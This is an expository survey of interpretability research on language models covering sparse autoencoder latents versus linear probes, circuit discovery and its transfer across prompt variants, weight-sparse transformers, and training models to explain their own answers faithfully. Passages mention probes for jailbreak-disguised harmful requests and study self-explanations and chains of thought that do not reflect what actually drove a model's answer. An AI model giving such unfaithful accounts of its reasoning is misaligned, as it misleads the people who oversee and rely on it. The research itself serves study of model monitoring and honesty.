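A phrase in another language may be an unfair test of a latent's meaning, because it looks completely different on the page. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested a more abstract concept in English: whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages and questions, to find the best single latents in Google's language model Gemma 2. On other SQuAD examples, the best latents were right about 80 percent of the time and a linear probe about 90 percent. The probe had an advantage because it had many more adjustable weights.

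They then applied the same latents and the same probe to four other datasets. The results varied greatly:

| New dataset | Best SAE latents | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Equations with or without an unknown variable | Several did well | Did well |
| Passages and questions similar to SQuAD | A few matched the linear probe | Similar to the best latents |
| Questions about real or invented celebrities | A few did fairly well | Did badly |
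| Yes/no questions about a passage | Did badly | Varied with the training sample |

The celebrity questions show that a latent can transfer better than a linear probe, but an engineer with only SQuAD examples could not have known which latent to choose. Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for several of the new datasets in an earlier layer of the model, but these were not the ones that did best on SQuAD. Combining several latents improved the score on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

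Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind obtained a clearer result on a practical safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (text meant to get past a chatbot's safeguards). They then tested the probes on shifted prompts, drawn from datasets and jailbreaks not used in training. A linear probe was nearly perfect on both the familiar and the shifted prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. A sparse probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on held-out prompts, but distinctly worse on the shifted ones.

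Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, and it too did significantly worse under distribution shift than a probe trained on the original activations. This probe could use the full reconstruction, so the small number of latents cannot explain its worse performance. The SAE had apparently discarded information about harmful intent. After these and other negative results, the team reduced its work on SAEs, though it did not call them useless.

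The results in vision are more favourable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers built on SAE latents were more accurate on shifted images than those built on the original activations. The researchers suspect that training the SAEs on ImageNet first helped by making the classes easier to separate. Whether latents help under distribution shift may therefore depend on how closely the SAE's training data match the task, as with chat data and refusals.

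### New combinations of familiar concepts

In these language experiments, linear probes usually did at least as well as latents, but they can also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trace this to superposition. An invented case with a single internal number shows the problem. A text about Japan adds 1 to the number and a text about cooking adds 3, and every training text about Japan is also about cooking. A probe for Japan learns to answer yes when the number is above 3.5:

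| Text is about | Number | Probe's answer | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | No | Yes |
| Cooking only | 3 | No | Yes |
| Japan and cooking | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Japan only | 1 | No (wrong) | No |

The probe classifies every training example correctly but gets the new combination wrong. Retraining on all four kinds of text would not help, because no single threshold separates 1 and 4 from 0 and 3. Anyone who knows the two amounts can work out the concepts from any total, but a linear rule cannot extract this information.

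Barin-Pacela and colleagues use results on sparse signals to estimate how much this matters. If a network represents a million concepts and 100 are active at once, then, ignoring constant factors, a non-linear method needs about 920 internal numbers to recover them, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,000, which is enough for the non-linear method but not the linear one.

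One experiment used artificial data, where the true directions were known, and left certain combinations of concepts out of training. Given those directions, an algorithm called FISTA was right on about 97 percent of new combinations. FISTA works out the active concepts separately for each input, adjusting its estimate step by step until it reproduces the input. An SAE's encoder instead learns one fixed calculation for all inputs, which may suit only the combinations in its training data.

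When the researchers kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its fixed encoder with FISTA, recovery did not improve meaningfully, because many of the learned directions were wrong. The ramen example suggests how this could happen. If all the training texts about Japan are about Japanese cooking, an SAE can reconstruct them with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and never learn a separate direction for Japan. A text about Japanese railways then gives (3, 0). Because the dictionary has no direction for Japan, even the best encoder can only combine positive amounts of cooking and Japanese cooking, and the closest it can get is 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (1.08, 1.44).

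Barin-Pacela and colleagues also learned dictionaries with a classical method that alternates between finding the active concepts with FISTA and improving the directions. With up to 500 concepts, its accuracy on new combinations was about 92 percent, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe. But with thousands of concepts, this method also learned poor directions and did worse than the linear probe. In a test with 100 concepts, more training data helped the classical method but not the SAEs.

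Every input in the artificial data is an exact sum of a few concepts, as the theory assumes, but real activity may not be. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, a linear probe 95.6 and an SAE 94.6. This order is consistent with the smaller artificial tests, but the classical method beat the probe by only 0.2 points, and the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark holds back particular combinations of concepts in natural text, so nobody has tested their explanation of the failure directly on a language model.

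### Discovery instead of detection

*Position* (2025) defends SAEs by distinguishing between detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones. Most of the tests with negative results involve known concepts, for which researchers can collect labelled examples and train a probe. An SAE needs no labelled examples, so it can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as an unknown source of bias in a model or an unexpected predictor of a health outcome.

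Wrong labels also do less harm when latents are used for discovery, because researchers can treat the pattern a latent suggests as a hypothesis and test it on the data without relying on the SAE again. Smith and colleagues used latents to find that the harmful and harmless prompts in their training data differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing the probes. This may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned to rely on formatting.

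Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a latent that separated human texts from ChatGPT texts in a dataset with an AUC of 0.82, but responded mainly to punctuation. They counted the last characters of the texts and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another latent led them to errors in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the result differed from the official label for 25 percent.

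In both cases, however, the researchers later reached the same conclusion without an SAE. They ran an ordinary linear probe for AI-written text on 2.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) of other text, and it was most active on punctuation. For CoLA, they read the sentences on which a linear probe disagreed with the official answers. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that early gains from SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. SAEs still have a practical advantage, because tools for browsing labelled latents already exist, and a single latent can isolate one pattern where a linear probe mixes several.

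If researchers use latents to explore a new collection of texts, the latents' labels need to be accurate for those texts too. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this by using latents as classifiers of text properties, both with labels made from one large set of chats and with labels remade for each dataset. For an SAE trained on a 70-billion-parameter language model, the distribution of F1 scores was similar on three datasets with very different content. Its latents were better classifiers than those of an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter model on data similar to the SAE's training texts, but no better on other data.

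## Circuits found on one set of prompts

Most behaviours need many parts of a network, such as neurons or latents, working together. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour. Researchers find circuits by experimenting on a chosen set of prompts, so a circuit may describe what the network does on those prompts but not on others.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

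Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure and test how well its results carry over to other prompts. One of their tasks is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". The search for a circuit has five steps:

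1. Write several hundred prompts of this kind. Pair each with a counterfactual prompt that lacks the clue, for example by replacing the second "John" with a random name.
2. Treat the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons, and an edge connects two nodes if one receives the other's output.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace what passes along one edge with its value from the counterfactual prompt. Measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls.
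4. Average each edge's effect over all the prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects.
5. Put counterfactual values on all the other edges and measure how much of the preference remains on held-out prompts.

The larger models in the study have about a million edges, so Rai and colleagues mostly estimate step 3 from gradients instead of testing every edge. The result of step 5 gives the circuit's faithfulness score:

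faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is the average gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong answer. In the empty circuit, every edge carries counterfactual values. Suppose the gap is 3.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for the circuit under test. The faithfulness is then (2.5 − 0.5)/(3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, which is the level researchers generally require. The score exceeds 1 if the circuit's gap is larger than the full model's, and it falls below 0 if the circuit's gap is smaller than the empty circuit's.

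### How the choice of prompts enters the result

A fixed template can make a wrong circuit look right. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, used prompts such as "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", which a small Transformer should complete with the pronoun for the first person, "her". Every prompt in the search named one man and one woman, so two rules fitted all of them:

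| Names in order | Correct pronoun | Rule: match the first name | Rule: opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia, Rita | her | her | him |
| Leo, Peter | him | him | her |

The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 percent when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Drori then ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well enough on the template. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. Both rules fit the template, much as both fit the first town's data in the bank analyst example.

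The counterfactual prompts can also hide part of a circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model reads Python code and must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair differ in the variable's type but use the same variable name. Swapping activations between the prompts changes nothing in the parts that carry the name, so those parts seem irrelevant even though the model needs them to look up the variable. Gao and colleagues avoid this by replacing a part's activation with its average over the training data.

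Averaging over prompts in step 4 causes a different problem, because different prompts may rely on different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition, as high as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the box task, compared with 0.60 for the box circuit.

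Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15 percent were shared only with the addition circuit, 55 percent only with the box circuit, 28 percent with both and 2 percent with neither. A high score therefore does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism. The result also depended on how the effects of edges were estimated. With a cruder method, the circuit from this mixture scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on the boxes.

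### Moving a circuit to another version of the task

Researchers usually assume that a model uses the same mechanism for all the prompts in a task. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it, and changed the complexity, the wording or the subject matter. In IOI, for example, they added a third person, used the passive voice or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". In the boxes task, they varied the number of objects from two to eight, and in lists of eight they varied which object the question was about.

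They used GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out tasks that a model could not do reliably. Every circuit contained 5 percent of the model's edges. For each pair of variants, they compared the circuit found on one variant with the circuit found on the other, using the second variant's test prompts:

shortfall = faithfulness of the target variant's own circuit − faithfulness of the transferred circuit

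Both circuits face the same prompts, so a harder variant does not by itself produce a shortfall.

A small shortfall may be due to the chance selection of test prompts. To estimate this variation, Rai and colleagues drew two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's 200 test prompts and computed the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on each. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise floor. The median floor was 5.6 points on a scale where 100 is the full model's performance, and the floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9. A transfer fails if the shortfall is greater than the larger of the two variants' floors.

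In GPT-2, for example, the IOI circuit found on "Person X" prompts scored 83 on those prompts, while the circuit found on ordinary names scored 56. The shortfall of 27 points is far above the floor of 4. In the other direction the scores were 73 and 60, so that transfer failed too. The 136 pairs had the following outcomes:

| Task | Both directions transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
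| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **All pairs** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Circuits transferred in both directions in about a third of the pairs. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from the box task, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Large and small failures also count equally. On addition, where the noise floors are very low, no shortfall was larger than about three points.

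### Why failure in one direction is not enough

A circuit can fail to transfer to another variant of a task because that variant needs everything the circuit does and more. In Llama, the IOI circuit for two people scored 0.57 on prompts with three people, while the three-person circuit scored 0.98. On two-person prompts, the three-person circuit also scored 0.98, and the two-person circuit scored 0.90. These results fit a single mechanism with extra parts for the third person. The two variants might instead use different mechanisms that partly overlap, and a transfer failure in one direction is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

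Transfer can also fail in one direction because one circuit performs poorly everywhere. In Qwen, the circuit for three boxes scored only 0.41 on its own prompts and 0.44 on prompts with eight boxes. The second score counts as a failed transfer in this comparison because the eight-box circuit scored 1.06 on the same prompts, even though the three-box circuit did no worse there than on its own prompts. In the other direction, the eight-box circuit scored 1.55 on three-box prompts. This counts as a successful transfer because there is no shortfall, although the circuit overshoots the full model by more than half.

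If both transfers fail, each circuit lacks something the other variant needs, so neither contains the other. Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms. Three of these, one in each model, compared prompts that use names with prompts that use "Person X". A fourth, in Llama, compared three-person prompts with prompts with an extra sentence. The other three compared questions about the last of eight boxes with questions about an earlier one.

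This evidence has limits. In three of the seven pairs, the smaller shortfall was no more than two points above the noise floor. The noise floor also accounts only for chance variation in the test prompts, but the circuit depends on which prompts the researchers used to find it. Circuits found on two separate halves of the same variant shared about 73 percent of their edges. For pairs of different variants, the typical overlap was about 70 percent when circuits transferred in both directions, 71 percent when they transferred in only one, and 62 percent when they transferred in neither. By this measure, most variants differed from each other hardly more than two samples of the same variant did.

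The limit of 5 percent of the edges could also produce two-way failures. If both variants use the same large mechanism but rely most heavily on different parts of it, the search would keep different parts for each, and neither circuit would work well on the other variant's prompts.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts for which similar edges matter, then finding one circuit per group. Their method needs no labels for individual prompts, though within a task the researchers specified the number of groups. In all seven pairs of variants, the method put most prompts from the two variants into different groups. In four of the pairs, the resulting circuits also clearly worked on different variants, compared with two when the researchers split the prompts at random. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random splitting.

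### Mechanisms that persist

The nine sequence pairs that transferred in both directions show that new prompts do not always need a new circuit. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) summarises several other studies that looked for the same mechanism across training stages, tasks and model sizes. Tigges and colleagues found that similar algorithms recur at different points in training and in models of different sizes, although the parts that carry them out vary. Prakash and colleagues found that further training on a narrower task often strengthens existing mechanisms instead of replacing them. Others found that related tasks reuse parts of the same circuits.

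Shao and colleagues tested whether a circuit in a small model helps to find one in a larger model. They scored the importance of 528 parts of a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters and learned a matrix that converts these scores into scores for 700 parts of the 3-billion-parameter version. They learned the matrix from five tasks and tested it on a different one. For the test, they built larger and larger circuits from the highest-scoring parts and measured the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

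The converted scores averaged 0.44 over six tasks, compared with 0.38 for scores computed directly on the larger model and 0.25 for a random matrix. The direct scores are a weak standard because they reached only 0.26 and 0.25 on the two arithmetic tasks, no better than random. When the researchers scrambled the small model's scores on a set of easy science questions, the converted scores still reached 0.40, compared with 0.47 without scrambling. Much of the success there apparently came from what the matrix had learned about the larger model, not from the small model's circuit. Transfer was weaker between models that differed more in size, and much weaker in the Qwen-2.5 family.

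### Transformers with most of their weights set to zero

Circuits are hard to find and read partly because almost every part of an ordinary network connects to many others. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, therefore trained Transformers with very few connections to predict the next token of Python code. After each training step, they keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. They start with all the weights in use and gradually reduce the number they keep, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

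Gao and colleagues measured readability with 20 simple tasks that each had two possible answers, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86 percent for the right answer, when every neuron or channel outside the circuit was frozen at its average activity over the training data. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task.

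The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. An early layer contains one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, so they probably take part in other behaviours too. In a forum post with the same title (2025), Gao describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". The paper reports that only some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

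Researchers used another circuit to correctly predict how its model would fail on unfamiliar inputs. The model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.07, for example, a 20-token text with two opening brackets would average 0.10 and be treated as a nested list, while one with a single opening bracket would average 0.05 and be treated as flat. If the nested list grew to 200 tokens with no more opening brackets, its average would fall to 0.01, and the model would wrongly close it with one bracket.

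The circuit came from one set of prompts, but Gao and colleagues had worked out its arithmetic and could calculate what would happen on others. They found that long nested lists did cause errors in the full model, as did unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

### The cost in capability

For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues plot this trade-off for each model size and find that a larger model can predict better with circuits of the same size, or equally well with smaller circuits.

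Both improve if the model gets wider while the number of nonzero weights stays fixed. For example, 10 million nonzero weights average 100 per neuron across 100,000 neurons, but only 25 across 400,000. Each neuron becomes easier to read, and training has more ways to arrange the same number of connections.

So far this has worked only in small models. Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes doing so as a challenge. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Better methods could reduce this, but current chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

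They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In preliminary experiments, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its internal activity into that of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A sparse model trained this way on a narrow but important set of prompts, such as those involving deception, might take much less compute to train than one that covers everything.

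### Follow-up tests in 2026

Drori's pronoun experiment used weight-sparse models and was part of an attempt to replicate the OpenAI results on simple English. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

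Drori also searched for a circuit that carries out a meaningless task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one that was right more than 95 percent of the time with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. By choosing what to remove, the search can apparently build a circuit for a behaviour that the model does not have. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that responded to men's names in the original network and to women's names in the reduced one.

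Drori attributes these faults to the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The experiments set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activity. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on the post recommends removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the parts outside the circuit, so that the search doesn't favour circuits that work only under one combination of removals.

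Comparisons between sparse and dense models depend on similar choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained both kinds to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. The sparse and dense circuits had little in common when compared by groups of connections, but seemed to share many of their ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, some heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule had broken the ties the same way for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

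Other researchers have tried to explain single weights without choosing a task first. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated method that uses a language model to test whether a weight's role is understandable across the full training distribution. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have understandable roles, a far larger share than in dense models. The method doesn't depend on one prompt template, but its explanations still describe what a weight does on data like the training data.

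## Language models trained to explain their own answers

Asking a language model why it gave an answer takes much less work than finding a circuit, which requires many experiments on the inside of a network. Researchers call the model's reply a self-explanation. It is easy to read, but nothing in the model's design makes it faithful. Unlike a predictor that receives only selected words, a language model reads the whole input and can afterwards name any part of it, whether or not that part affected its answer.

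Researchers can train a model to explain its own answers more faithfully, even without knowing the correct explanations in advance. They edit many inputs, measure how the model's answers change and turn the results into short explanations. They then train the model further on these explanations, a step called fine-tuning. To score its explanation of a new input, they make the edit that the explanation implies and run the model again.

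### One explanation and its test

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, applied this method to Tulu-2, an open chat model, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used three tasks: judging whether a tweet is positive or negative (Sentiment140), whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) and which topic a news headline belongs to (AGNews). To find the most important word in a text, they redacted each word in turn and measured

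influence of a word = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without the word)

One of their examples is "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative. Suppose it gives that answer a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.40 without "hate" and to 0.90 without "early". The influences are 0.55 and 0.05, so the training explanation uses "hate". Doi and colleagues wrote it in three styles:

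| Style | What the model must produce | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The most important word | hate | Redact that word and ask for the sentiment again |
| Redaction | The text with that word blacked out | I REDACTED waking up early | Ask for the sentiment of this text |
| Counterfactual | An edited text that should get a different answer | I love waking up early | Ask for the sentiment of this text |

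An explanation passes if the answer changes, and a program can check this for thousands of texts. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a request for an explanation can influence the decision, so the model gives its answer before anyone asks for an explanation.

Passing the test shows only that the edit changes the answer. Other words may have mattered too, and redacted tweets may be out-of-distribution, like the altered photographs in deletion tests. A failure doesn't prove the explanation wrong either, since a tweet such as "I hate this awful, miserable morning" may contain no single word whose removal changes the answer.

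Such texts limit how high the scores can go. Among 1,000 training tweets, redacting the most influential word changed the answer for only 34 percent with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. Because there were only two possible answers, redacting any other single word could not have changed more of them. Doi and colleagues call their training explanations "pseudo-faithful" because about two thirds of them fail the test, though they pass more often than the explanations the models gave before training.

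### Scores after training

Each model trained on about 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from its original training as a chat model. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed before and after:

| Style and model size | Tweets | Implication | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, 7B | 12.0 → 30.0 | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.8 → 19.9 |
| Attribution, 13B | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
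| Redaction, 7B | 10.2 → 27.1 | 24.4 → 35.5 | 23.7 → 32.3 |
| Redaction, 13B | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Counterfactual, 7B | 17.3 → 24.1 | 7.6 → 17.0 | 8.7 → 24.9 |
| Counterfactual, 13B | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 cases, including all six for tweets. The attribution scores for tweets are close to the ceilings of 34 and 30 percent, so the trained models probably found a decisive word in most of the tweets that had one. Models fine-tuned on the correct sentiments instead of explanations scored 12.6 and 14.1 percent on the same test, so extra practice at the task does not explain the gains.

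The scores leave out explanations that broke the instructions, for example by redacting two words instead of one. This affects the comparison because the models often broke the instructions before training. On the implication task, only 536 of the larger model's 4,998 counterfactuals were usable before training, compared with 4,874 afterwards. Among usable counterfactuals, the score fell from 24.3 to 19.2 percent, but as a share of all 4,998 it rose from 2.6 to 18.7 percent. The training therefore partly taught the models to follow the format.

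Such scores rise with model size as well as with training. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling of model size went with a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of self-explanations that changed the model's prediction.

### New tasks and new styles

A model that has learned to pick out words such as "hate" could pass the test on tweets without learning anything general about its own answers. Doi and colleagues therefore tried the larger model on tasks for which it had seen no explanations. After attribution training on tweets, the share of its explanations that passed rose by 0.072 on the implication task and by 0.044 on headlines. Training directly on those tasks had raised it by 0.122 and 0.096, so training on tweets gave roughly half the benefit. For headlines the model named words such as "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks", so it was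 not just looking for emotional words.

Redaction and counterfactual explanations did not carry over reliably to new tasks. The same difference appeared when the prompt allowed more than one word. When explanations were the same length, only attribution training helped consistently.

Doi and colleagues also report that training a model in one style of explanation improved its explanations in the others. For instance, a model that had learned to name important words in tweets wrote more faithful redactions and counterfactuals. But few of these explanations were usable. After attribution training, the larger model produced a valid redaction for 175 of 5,000 tweets and for only one of 5,000 headlines. The improvement in redaction is therefore based on a small and possibly unusual group of tweets.

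Two later studies used other training methods and also found limits to transfer. In one, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah and Siegel (2026) rewarded models for disclosing what had affected their answers. The models' faithfulness score rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 on familiar tasks and 0.691 on new ones. Transfer was weaker when the kind of influence changed, from random inserted words to phrases expressing the user's opinion.

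Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models on the reasoning they write before an answer. They inserted cues such as a professor's supposed opinion and rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer with the cue removed. The second model's score rose by 35 points for these cues, but by only 2 points when the input was changed to a related question, such as one with "most" replaced by "least". The gains did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for it.

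### When the model changes but its training explanations do not

Fine-tuning a model on explanations can also change the answers being explained. Doi and colleagues report that the smaller model's accuracy on headlines fell from 75.0 to 53.2 percent after attribution training, although they describe performance as sufficiently maintained. The training explanations still describe the model as it was before fine-tuning, so a model that learned them perfectly might explain the earlier model's answers instead of its own.

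In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how the original Qwen3-8B would answer an exam question if a hint were removed. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got the whole prediction right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for a trained Llama model of similar size and 8.9 percent for Qwen3-8B without explanation training. The copy's advantage over the Llama model suggests that it used information about its own workings that the Llama model lacked. However, the test checked the copy's predictions only against the original model's answers, not against the answers the copy itself would give after training.

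Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, asked whether such a model explains the behaviour of the original model or its own behaviour after training. Suppose the original model answers A to a question that includes "Hint: A", and B without the hint. The model is then trained on the explanation that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, it answers B with or without the hint. If it still predicts a change, it is repeating its training data, and if it predicts no change, it is describing its current behaviour.

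They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and added a penalty for giving different answers from before. Even so, on the exam questions, the trained model's behaviour differed from the original's in about a fifth of the held-out cases. These cases can separate the two possibilities, much as the applicants with only one feature did at the invented bank. The last column of the table shows how often the model's explanation sided with its current behaviour when the old and new explanations disagreed:

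| Task | Input | Cue to be removed | Sided with current behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-MMLU | A multiple-choice exam question | A hint naming one of the options | 79% |
| AITA | A Reddit story in which the model judges who is at fault | An instruction placed before the story | 82% |
| Refusal | A harmless or harmful request | A description of the user's role, such as sex-education teacher | 63% |

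Across all held-out exam questions, the explanation-trained model's explanations matched its own behaviour 88 percent of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5 percent of the time. The original model's explanations matched its own behaviour in only 14 to 18 percent of cases on the three tasks, even with worked examples in the prompt.

Guo and colleagues checked two less interesting explanations for this result. The first was that the trained model reacted to every hint in the same way, so one stock reply was always right. But the model identified both changes and non-changes well, with F1 scores above 88 percent for each. The second was that its new behaviour was easier for any model to explain. To test this, they trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the new behaviour and its explanations. The copy matched the new explanations 78.5 percent of the time, so these explanations were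 no easier to learn than the old ones.

The penalty on changed answers was essential. Without it, the model's behaviour moved much further from that of the original model, and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training explanations have to stay mostly true of the model while it learns. In one experiment they kept updating the training explanations but made a fixed share of them wrong. The model's own explanations tracked its behaviour when at least 70 percent of the training explanations were right, but not when 60 percent or fewer were.

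Some of their results do not fit this account. Higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each training step) moved the behaviour further from the original, yet widened the gap in favour of the current model. Fine-tuning that adjusts fewer of the model's parameters often removed the gap, even though the behaviour had still changed.

### Following changes from other training

Companies rarely train a model for explanations alone, so Guo and colleagues combined the explanation training with other training. In one test, the model also learned answers to nonsense questions about invented science, without explanations. It then correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answer on 90.5 percent of these questions, and on 79.8 percent of new nonsense questions whose answers it had never learned. It usually followed the hint on the new questions, so predicting that its answer would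 change was easy. But it also had to predict which answer it would choose without the hint, and those answers were spread almost evenly over four options.

Other tests added chat logs, warmly worded replies, web text or blunt refusals to the training data, and each changed the model's behaviour on the exam questions or the refusal task. In each case, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour better than its original behaviour. They also matched the new behaviour better than explanations from a model without the added training.

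These results count against the simplest version of the worry that a trained explainer only repeats its training data. Such a model would have tended to give the old explanations where old and new disagreed, and it could not have explained the nonsense questions, for which it had seen no explanations. But the explanation training ran alongside the other training, so the tests do not show that a finished explainer stays accurate if a company later retrains the model without further explanation training.

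The range of questions was also narrow. Each model was trained and tested on one type of cue, which the question named. Predicting what happens without a known hint is easier than noticing an influence that nobody has mentioned. Guo and colleagues leave transfer between types of explanation task for future work.

### Whether the model observes itself

The trained model may simply work out what it would answer without the hint and compare the two answers. Guo and colleagues found signs that its explanations reuse the computation behind its answers. When they copied internal activity from one question to another, the effects on the answer and the explanation correlated at 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model.

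In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that accurate reports of this kind do not establish introspection in a strong sense, in which a model represents its own internal states as such. They also show that some apparent self-knowledge requires no access to those states. In one earlier experiment, language models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the labels equally well.

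Guo and colleagues make no claim about awareness, and a user who only wants to predict the model's answers does not need one. Awareness matters more to someone who hopes a self-explanation will reveal a cause that no one has thought to test.

A match between a model's explanations and its behaviour does not show whether training changed the explanations or the behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes both adjusting a model's explanations to fit its behaviour and adjusting its behaviour to fit its stated principles. If a model claims to ignore hints, training can therefore make that claim more faithful by teaching the model to ignore them.

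### Explanations that lead other models to the same answer

All the tests so far compare an explanation with the model that gave it. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, asked whether one model's explanation leads other models to the same answer. They studied five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They took one model's chain of thought, had a separate model remove any explicit statement of the answer, and gave the result to the other models in place of their own chains. They also tried chains assembled sentence by sentence from several models.

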